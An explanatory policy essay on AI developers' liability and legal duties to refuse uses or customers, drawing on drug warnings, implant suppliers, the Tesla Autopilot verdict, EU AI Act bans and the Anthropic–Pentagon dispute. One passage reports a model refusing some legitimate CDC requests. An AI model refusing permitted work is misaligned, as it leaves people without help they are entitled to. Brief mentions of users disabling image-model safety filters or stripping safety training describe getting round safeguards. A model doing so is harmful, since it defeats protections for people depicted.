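In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning for antidepressants. It had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs, compared with 2% on a placebo. None of the patients killed themselves. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to young adults.

*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used records from 11 US health plans for 2000 to 2010 to compare what happened after the warnings with a projection of the earlier trend. By the second year, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection among adolescents, 24% below it among young adults, and 14.5% below it among older adults, to whom the warnings did not apply.

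Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose 22% above the trend among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults. Lu and colleagues treated these poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts and concluded that the warnings might have harmed people by deterring treatment, though they found no change in deaths by suicide. Barber, Azrael and Miller objected that poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that better data showed no rise in attempts. The evidence that prescribing fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that self-harm rose. The study also cannot separate the effects of the warnings from those of the alarming news coverage that came with them.

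The two warnings may have had different effects because the cisapride warning required doctors to check every patient against a list of illnesses and medicines, while doctors could respond to the antidepressant warning by prescribing less, and worried parents could refuse the pills. If the same is true of AI, customers who need a precise warning about heart attacks without chest pain may fail to act on it, while a broad notice such as "unsafe for health questions" may lead careful customers to give up useful products. Some of the clinic chain's patients, for example, presumably went to hospital sooner because the chatbot told them to.

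### Restricted distribution

Since 2007 the FDA has had explicit power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme for a particular drug. The mildest only supply information, while stricter ones control who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. For isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects, doctors, pharmacies and patients must enrol. If a patient can become pregnant, the pharmacy may not dispense the drug until a central system confirms that she has met the requirements, including a negative pregnancy test.

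Cisapride came under similar controls before REMS existed. According to *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*, American patients could still obtain it after its withdrawal if they met certain criteria and joined an investigational programme. A complete ban would have denied it to some patients with severe stomach disorders for whom no other drug was as good.

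Restrictions can fail if nobody checks whether people follow them. Certain fast-acting fentanyl products are safe only for cancer patients whose bodies already tolerate opioids. From 2012 an FDA safety programme, known as a REMS, required prescribers to enrol and pass a test about this. For a 2019 article in *JAMA*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues obtained the programme's own assessments, in which insurance claims indicated that between about a third and just over half of the patients were not opioid-tolerant. The programme had tested whether prescribers knew the rule but did not check whether they applied it. In 2020 the FDA began to require prescribers to document a patient's tolerance with each prescription.

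Even when controls work, they can also make drugs harder to get. When the isotretinoin programme moved to a new computer system in December 2021, many patients could not get their medicine. In 2025 the FDA ended the programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that requires blood tests, because it concluded that the restrictions were no longer necessary and limited access to the drug.

A developer that supplies a model through an API could run something like a REMS, for example by requiring test results from a customer before enabling the model for triage. The fentanyl programme suggests that a customer's signature on a form would achieve little unless the developer also checked what the product did. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no equivalent point at which to make these checks.

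### How implant makers lost their suppliers

The closest precedent for AI supply chains involves a jaw implant made by a small American company called Vitek. The FDA approved the implant in 1983, and surgeons quickly adopted it, but several years later they found that it could break apart and damage the surrounding bone. Facing many lawsuits, Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and its patients sought compensation from DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer used in the implant.

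DuPont had told buyers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they would have to rely on their own medical judgment. It often cited scientific literature on bad reactions to finished implants. Each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. Patients and their spouses still filed 651 suits. DuPont won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

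DuPont changed its policy before the litigation ended. In a letter of January 1993, it told customers that it would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year and supply makers of temporary implants only under special contracts. Galasso and Luo reprint the letter in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, facing suits over silicone breast implants, had stopped supplying permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The companies were refusing makers of heart valves and pacemakers that had no connection to Vitek.

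Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier may leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose that making the material costs nothing, demand at price p is 1 − p, and the supplier expects to lose l on lawsuits for every unit it sells. Its profit is then

(p − l)(1 − p), which is highest when p = (1 + l)/2.

Without lawsuits, the supplier charges 0.50 and sells 0.50 units. If lawsuits cost it an amount l of 0.5 per unit sold, it charges 0.75 and sells half as much. If l is above 1, it loses money on every sale, because no customer will pay more than 1, so it does best to leave the risky market and keep its other customers. For DuPont, implants were a trivial market, and the lawsuits were hugely expensive by comparison, even though it was winning them.

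Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had separate problems. According to their 2019 draft, implant patenting fell 36% relative to patenting for other devices after 1990, and applications to the FDA for new implants fell too. The gap in patenting widened as more suppliers withdrew, and it was larger for American firms than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This pattern makes it less likely that patients had simply lost interest in implants. The published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), reports no significant effect on the suppliers' own polymer patents.

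Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects companies that supply materials or components for implants unless they also make or sell the implant, or their materials don't meet the agreed specifications. It also lets them seek early dismissal from lawsuits, which addressed DuPont's main problem. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present this recovery as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the Act's effect.

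The cost of the missing devices is uncertain. Galasso and Luo calculate a loss of $11.9 billion a year across four types of device if hospitals had adopted the new products at typical rates, and $4.1 billion at the lowest rate on record. Both figures assume that a device nobody developed would have been as valuable as those already on sale. Neither subtracts the value of injuries avoided because fewer new implants reached patients.

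Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, since harms are hard to predict and many of the companies building products are small enough to go bankrupt. If the clinic chain were one of them and failed, its injured patient would sue the developer, and the developer might then stop selling to regional clinics.

DuPont's polymer worked as intended, and improving it would not have made the jaw implant safe. An AI model, however, may itself be faulty, in which case the developer can correct it for everyone. Health care is also a large market for AI developers, whereas polymer suppliers earned about 0.005% of their revenue from implants. Developers therefore seem more likely to refuse small or unusual customers than to leave medicine altogether. An AI version of the 1998 Act would have to distinguish faults in the model from faults in the product built on it. Otherwise, it would excuse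 developers from correcting model faults that no one else can correct.

### Autopilot on the wrong road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

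Tesla's owner's manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver", according to Judge Beth Bloom's pre-trial ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The crash happened at a T-junction between two-lane country roads, where Tesla's software still let McGee use Autopilot.

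The software could distinguish such a road from a highway. Off the highway it held the car to 45 mph, until McGee pressed the accelerator and overrode the limit. Tesla also had a record of how he drove. In three months the car had shut Autopilot off 23 times because he was not paying attention, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". He could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash.

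Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains the two main design claims. One was that Autopilot ran outside its "operational design domain", the conditions its designers built it to handle. The other was that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

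Tesla had a serious reply about causation. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that turning Autopilot off on that road would not have stopped him from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. The plaintiffs argued that months of using Autopilot on unsuitable roads had made him complacent. McGee partly supported this by describing the system as a "copilot" that he expected to avoid crashes. Bloom left the question to the jury.

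She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had failed to warn. The dashboard messages told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so she considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention injury and death. McGee had not read it, which usually defeats such a claim in Florida, but an expert testified that drivers had trouble finding the warnings on the car's touchscreen.

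In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Rane writes that the jury found Tesla's attempt to blame McGee unconvincing. The jurors did blame him more than Tesla, but they did not accept that his carelessness excused the company altogether.

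Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit is pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. This limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment.

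NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects that the award holds a 2019 car to today's standards. Tesla's expert had tested 2019 cars from three other makers to show that none of their systems would have prevented a crash like this one. Those tests are relevant to whether Tesla's emergency braking was defective, but not to the complaint that Tesla allowed Autopilot on that road, because Tesla could have blocked it there without better sensors.

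*Benavides* isn't typical of Autopilot trials. In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla over a crash that killed a driver, Micah Lee. According to Fortune (2023), the plaintiffs claimed that a manufacturing defect had made the car swerve, and Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and might not have turned Autopilot on. Benavides Leon had bought nothing from Tesla and agreed to none of its terms.

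In December 2023, before her family's trial, Tesla recalled more than two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety agency, concluded that the controls on Autopilot's Autosteer feature might not prevent misuse. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks away from highways and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts. It did not confine Autosteer to the roads named in the manual.

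NHTSA opened an investigation of the recall four months later. It had learned of crashes involving updated cars, and in May 2024 it counted 20. It was also concerned that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy to reverse. The count can't be used to judge whether the update made crashes rarer, because it doesn't account for how far the cars drove. But an optional safeguard is a weak response to drivers who already ignore instructions.

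An AI developer is in a position somewhat like Tesla's if its terms forbid medical triage but its model still answers triage questions. The similarity depends on what the developer can see. Tesla's software could identify the kind of road the car was on, whereas a model may receive only a few sentences, with no reliable way to determine whether a patient, a novelist or a nursing student wrote them. The comparison is closest when a developer has logs showing repeated misuse by an identifiable customer and keeps serving that customer without further checks.

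### Does liability make products safer?

The three states supporting Tesla argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Scholars disagree more broadly about whether product liability is worth having at all. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that for many widely sold products it probably is not. Companies already want to avoid bad publicity and regulators already set safety standards, so lawsuits add little. Many victims also have insurance that covers much of their loss. And for each dollar that reaches a victim through a lawsuit, they estimated, the parties and courts spend roughly another dollar.

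Their evidence on safety came from a few studies, including research on cars and private aircraft that found no clear improvement in accident rates as liability grew. They acknowledged that the research was thin. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that it was much too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. A study that detects no effect on accidents may have missed one, and regulators often act late or lack information. Goldberg and Zipursky also argued that liability lets an injured person hold a company to account, which has a value that accident statistics don't measure.

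Since then, economists have found that liability can either discourage or encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo's work on implants is the clearest evidence that it discourages innovation, but they also review research suggesting the opposite. In 1993, Viscusi and Moore found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to want safer devices.

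*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that after lawsuits involving one kind of medical device, firms introduced fewer new devices of that kind. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, patenting did not slow, and firms appeared to develop safer products. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) found that after the FDA relaxed its approval rules for some devices, severe injuries and other serious incidents did not increase overall, and they fell where manufacturers faced more liability. Rogers considers this consistent with liability partly replacing advance review, though safety standards may also have contributed.

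These results are reasonably consistent with each other if the effect of liability depends on who bears it. A device maker that fears lawsuits can redesign its device, but DuPont could only stop selling. The developer of a general-purpose model can be in either position, depending on whether the failure comes from its model or from what a customer built around it.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument also depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI. Reputation puts little pressure on a company when buyers have no public scores to compare, as with clinic chatbots. American regulators do not yet set safety standards for general-purpose models comparable to those for cars. And the patient at the clinic, like Benavides Leon beside the parked Tahoe, did not choose the product that injured her, so she could not have protected herself by buying from a safer company.

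## Can the law make a developer refuse a use or a customer?

Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. AI developers can often do the same, prohibiting uses in their terms without blocking them. Legislators have removed that choice for only a short list of uses. For other uses, a developer's duty to refuse depends mostly on what it knows about the customer.

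### Uses the EU bans outright

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025. They include building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately, and inferring people's emotions from their faces or voices at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The fine for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

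The developer of a specialised product can comply by not selling it, but with a general-purpose model, a banned use and a lawful one may look identical. Suppose a call centre sends recordings to a model and asks whether the speakers sound angry. Article 5 allows this if the speakers are customers but not if they are the call centre's own staff, and the audio alone does not show which they are. The call centre, not the developer, would be breaking the law, because the emotion ban covers suppliers only when they supply a system for that purpose. In non-binding guidelines issued in February 2025, the European Commission still expects developers to exclude banned uses in their terms and to build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

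Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Pressure for new rules had grown after Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained picture-editing functions in late December 2025. Users then flooded the site with sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, as Seck and Maier recount in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (2026).

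The European Union's July 2026 regulation bars developers from putting a system on the EU market if it is meant to produce such material. The ban also covers other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material out of them and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. According to the law firm Cooley, this second test applies only if users can get the material without significant technical modification, and systems already on the market are not exempt.

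The regulation suggests several safeguards:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse;
- filtering requests and outputs;
- restricting uses;
- detecting abuse and acting on reports of it.

Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A developer can restrict use through a clause in its terms of use, but it could hardly demonstrate that the clause alone prevents anything. A developer that keeps control of its system, for instance by running it on a website, may also need ways to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

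A developer can test for this weakness by asking its system several hundred times to undress a photograph of a clothed volunteer. Consent is harder to check, because a picture of a willing adult looks the same as a picture of an unwilling former partner. If a system is meant for intimate images, the developer therefore has to distribute it in a way that lets users collect and show proof of consent. Deployers break the law only if they use a system in order to make the banned material, so a company whose software produces such an image by accident does not break it.

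These bans are AI developers' clearest legal duty to refuse a use. They apply whatever the developer knows about a particular customer, and a developer cannot avoid them by failing to test for an outcome it should have foreseen. Legislators could write them this way partly because the harm is usually visible in the picture itself. By contrast, the clinic chatbot's advice to rest was harmful only because of who received it, and Article 5 does not ban medical triage.

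### State bans on AI therapy

Some American states have banned a use of AI that is closer to triage. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a law the same year barring companies from supplying an AI system specifically programmed to provide mental health care, or claiming that a system can provide it.

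A company that sells a therapy chatbot has to withdraw it from these states or put a licensed professional in charge. The developer of the underlying model has to do much less, because it is not offering therapy and neither law expressly requires it to check what its customers offer. It could usually find out easily, because an app that provides therapy has to advertise the fact, and the app maker's instructions to the model will probably describe that use.

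Both laws are weakest when nobody describes the service as therapy. A company can rename its product a wellness companion, and people can confide in a general chatbot, like the one at issue in the families' lawsuits against OpenAI. A ban that depends on how a company presents its product is easy to enforce, but it leaves out many of the conversations that worried legislators.

California's rule is narrower still. Since January 2026, it has barred developers and deployers from using terms that falsely imply a licensed professional is providing care. The clinic chain could not call its chatbot "Nurse Ana" in California, but this law would not stop the chatbot from giving the same advice under another name.

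### Supplying a customer known to be dangerous

American law requires companies to refuse some customers altogether. Under federal sanctions, a US company generally may not provide services to people and organisations on government lists, and it can face civil penalties even if it did not know whom it was serving. Companies can comply by screening customers' names against these lists, but no such list exists for reckless clinics.

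For customers who aren't on any list, the closest rule is negligent entrustment. The *Restatement of the Law Second, Torts*, an earlier summary of American injury law, applies it to anyone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. If that person hurts someone, the supplier may have to pay damages. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend.

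In 2012 Janet Delana called a gun shop in Missouri and asked it not to sell a gun to her daughter, who had a severe mental illness. Two days later the shop sold the daughter one, and within hours she had killed her father. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), Missouri's Supreme Court let the mother's claim for negligent entrustment proceed. Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected a negligent entrustment claim in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), a suit against the companies that made and sold the rifle used in the Sandy Hook school shooting. The families argued that it was negligent to sell such rifles to civilians at all, but the doctrine required a reason to think the particular recipient was dangerous.

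Most AI developers, like the rifle's maker, know that some of their customers will do harm but not which ones. A developer comes closer to the gun shop's position if somebody warns it about a customer. Suppose a nurse at the clinic chain had written to the developer that the chatbot had told two people with heart attacks to stay at home, and the developer had done nothing. The injured patient would have a much stronger argument that the developer should have cut off the chain or at least investigated. A developer that provides its model through an API also has more chances to refuse a customer than a gun shop does, because it supplies the model anew with every request and can stop at any time.

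Her lawyers would still face the dispute over whether software is a product, since courts developed this rule for physical objects. They would also have to deal with the phrase "reason to know", which in the Restatement means having facts from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. It is narrower than "should know", which can include a duty to find out. A developer that never looks at what its customers are doing may therefore be safer under this doctrine than one that looks but is slow to act.

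### What an acceptable-use policy can do

Most limits on AI uses come from contracts. OpenAI's policies of October 2025, for example, barred customers from providing tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Such a term gives the developer a right to suspend a customer that breaks it, but doesn't normally require the developer to do so. An injured patient usually can't enforce a contract between two companies.

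How well a developer can detect a breach depends on how it supplies the model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, describes two versions of the company's Claude model. For the commercial version, Anthropic trains the model to behave safely, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The version for national security agencies records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. The usage policy for that version is "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic can't directly see whether users follow it.

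The same ruling shows a drawback of stricter controls. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous germs will also block some of the people who work to contain them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to let the agency do its job.

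If triage had been a forbidden use, the developer could have detected the clinic chain's breach fairly easily. A business customer's chatbot usually sends standing instructions along with each conversation, and the clinic chain's instructions would have described a service that sorts patients by urgency. Software that scanned those instructions for forbidden uses might have found the breach on the first day. The developer could also have asked the chain, when it opened the account, what it was building.

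Health-care customers, however, often want contracts that limit how long a supplier keeps patients' data and who may read it. Those terms protect privacy but make misuse harder to detect. A developer also has a selfish reason to accept them, because monitoring can create evidence against it. The patient's lawyers would present in court any record showing that the developer's software had flagged the clinic chain and nobody had acted. Without such software, they would have to persuade the court that the developer should have built it.

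### Ruling out a use to avoid a duty

An acceptable-use policy can also free a developer from duties that it would otherwise have. The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act does not cover technology that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, provided that:

- nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions, such as hiring or lending;
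- an acceptable-use policy forbids using its output in such decisions.

The first condition covers what any "person" does with the technology, not just what the developer does. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, that chatbot probably loses the exemption, and the employer has a deployer's duties. The developer avoids those duties as long as it did not market, configure or license the chatbot for hiring.

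Under Article 25(2) of the EU's AI Act, which will apply in December 2027 at the earliest, a developer will similarly be able to escape its duty to pass on known failures by clearly ruling out high-risk uses. The Colorado exemption also depends on how the product is marketed, so a developer can't rely on terms that forbid hiring decisions while its sales staff pitch the chatbot to recruiters. Article 25(2) has no separate marketing condition, but the Act takes sales material into account when defining a system's intended purpose. Neither exemption requires the developer to enforce its own limit.

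In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed letting developers of general-purpose AI avoid certain duties by excluding high-risk uses. Developers would have had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion would not have counted if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A developer that detected misuse would have had to take proportionate steps to stop it. Article 25(2) of the AI Act includes none of these conditions.

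The developer in the clinic case might not qualify for either exemption. It said only that it had not validated its model for triage, and both laws require something closer to a prohibition. Its lawyers could fix this by adding a sentence that prohibits using the model for triage.

There is a good case for letting such a sentence count, because it gives customers notice before they build anything and leaves the duties with the company that chose the risky use and can test for it. A developer that had to supervise every customer would read a lot of private data. It might also refuse whole groups of customers because a few were risky, as DuPont did with the makers of heart valves.

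A developer can easily add a sentence to its terms forbidding a use. If that sentence removes duties, every well-advised developer will include it, and customers will learn to ignore it, as people ignore most terms of use. The exemption also lets developers withhold information from the customers most likely to need it. A clinic chain that builds a triage tool on a model whose terms forbid triage takes a greater risk than one with the developer's support, yet under Article 25(2) the developer could withhold its record of heart attacks the model missed.

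The second argument seems stronger when a developer can see what its customers are doing. The Council's conditions would have dealt with most of it without requiring constant surveillance, since developers would have had to act only on misuse they detected or heard about. But that would also have given developers a reason not to look for misuse. The new bans on intimate images avoid this problem because they depend on whether the safeguards work. Legislators could apply the same test to a forbidden use that is easy to recognise from a customer's standing instructions.

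### Who pays when a customer ignores the limit

Colorado's act also requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer when an automated decision leads to unlawful discrimination, according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for, so an employer that ignores the developer's limit faces the claim alone.

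That protection may be weaker than it looks, because another paragraph preserves any liability that a developer has "separate and apart" from this part of the act. A job applicant could argue that the developer itself broke Colorado's older discrimination laws, and a court would have to decide which paragraph prevails.

The act also restricts indemnities, which are promises by one company to cover another's legal costs or damages. A contract between a developer and a deployer can't make either company pay for the other's part in the discrimination. But a developer may rely on an indemnity if the deployer used the system in an unintended way and the developer had provided the documentation the act requires. Both companies may buy insurance.

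The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, takes nearly the opposite approach. It is a model bill, a draft that state legislatures can adopt. Under the bill, if a defective frontier model causes harm, the developer, distributors and deployers whose conduct contributed to the harm are jointly and severally liable. This usually means the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and the company that pays can then seek contributions from the rest.

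Under the model bill, a developer escapes liability only if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning and writing instructions for a chatbot don't count as substantial alterations. The bill also gives a developer no defence merely because a customer ignored its acceptable-use policy. It voids promises to indemnify a frontier developer, but a developer could still promise to indemnify its customers.

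Suppose the clinic's patient lost $1 million, and a jury blamed the clinic chain for 70% of the loss and the developer for 30%. The chain, including its insurance, can pay only $200,000.

| Rule | Developer pays | Chain pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative fault | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Relative fault, with Colorado's protection for unintended uses | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
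| Joint and several liability, as in the model bill | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

In Colorado, an ordinary injury claim would fall in the first row. The new act's rules on fault cover only discrimination, but the state replaced joint liability with relative fault in most injury cases in 1986. The second row would apply only if she sued for discrimination, claiming that the chatbot served women worse than men. It is uncertain whether an unintended difference would be enough under Colorado law.

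The act's exemption for clinics would not clearly settle the matter either. It removes the act's disclosure rules and definitions but keeps the rules on fault, so a court would have to apply the fault rules without the definitions they rely on.

An indemnity could leave her worse off. If the chain had promised to reimburse the developer, the developer could pay her $300,000 and then claim that amount from the chain. She and the developer would then be competing for the same $200,000, and if the developer collected it first, she would end up with $300,000 instead of $500,000. Voiding the promise prevents this. It also stops a developer from using a contract with a small customer to avoid paying for its own carelessness.

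The outcome in the third row is best for the patient. It also gives the developer a strong reason to choose its customers carefully, but the developer would mainly check whether they could pay. A large hospital group with careless staff would be a safer customer financially than a careful clinic with little insurance. The developer would pay $800,000 even if the jury had put its fault at 1%. DuPont feared a similar outcome when Vitek went bankrupt.

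A court might reduce what the developer owes, because the model bill makes each company liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and that wording does not fit well with making one company pay for the whole loss. Some states compromise, such as Texas, where a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the fault. The developer here would pay $300,000 under that rule.

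### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't refuse anyone access. Weights can also leak from a limited release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta later published newer versions for anyone to download, under a policy that forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported, citing academic papers, that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on one of these versions. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised, but it couldn't stop the researchers by suspending an account.

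Negligent entrustment hardly applies when a stranger downloads a system. The EU's new bans do apply, but they take account of how the developer released it. Developers must put reasonable safeguards in place before release. If people later get around those safeguards, developers need only take corrective measures that are reasonable for an open release. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, had argued for a similar rule, under which open-source developers would not be liable for others' misuse of their systems if they took appropriate precautions and did not explicitly make sexualised deepfakes easier to produce.

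Some precautions are harder to undo after release than others. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, could switch off its safety filter by changing a few lines of code. A developer that relied on such a filter today would probably fail the EU's test, because the change is foreseeable and requires little skill. Removing sexual images from the training data is harder to undo, because a user would have to retrain the model to restore its ability to generate them. The regulation does not specify whether retraining that takes an afternoon on rented computers is a "significant technical modification".

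The Future of Life Institute's bill is much stricter. A developer remains responsible for any modification that it knew, or should have known, the release would enable. It has been clear for years that users can remove safety training from an open model, so a developer could rarely blame the person who did it. Many companies would probably stop publishing their most capable models. That would prevent some misuse, but it would also hurt clinics that run a downloaded model on their own computers to keep patients' data on site. Legislators who want to prevent a particular harm could instead require developers to test, before release, how easily someone can undo the safeguards, because developers can't withhold a model once they have released it.

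### When the customer is a government

In late 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began a dispute with Anthropic, its supplier, by telling the company to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He based the proposed limits on the company's knowledge of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". To that extent, the restriction rested on a limitation that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was partly political, because it believed existing law did not account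 for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

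The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company's conduct did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access Claude once the department had installed it. She also accepted that the department could buy from another supplier.

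On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department thought its contract allowed. The ruling let the department continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

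On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

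Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

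Thayer's concern is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, since no commander wants to discover a model's limits during an operation. It is a weaker ground for the wider penalties, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its limits, could not see whether the department was following them, and had offered to help it move to a different product.

No American AI statute required Anthropic to refuse either use, and the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The limits came only from the company's contract. If the September ruling stands, a developer can still tell the Pentagon that its model is not reliable enough for a task, but it may lose its other defence business if it insists on prohibiting that use.

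## Who enforces these duties, and how do they prove what a developer knew?

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, so it could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract. Anyone enforcing a developer's own duties has a similar problem. To show that a developer withheld a known limitation, an enforcer must first find out that the developer knew about it, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. In Europe, regulators are mainly responsible for enforcement. In the United States, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and people who sue over their own injuries enforce these duties.

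### The AI Office's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three steps. The office can require a developer to hand over documents, such as its technical documentation. If these leave questions open, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

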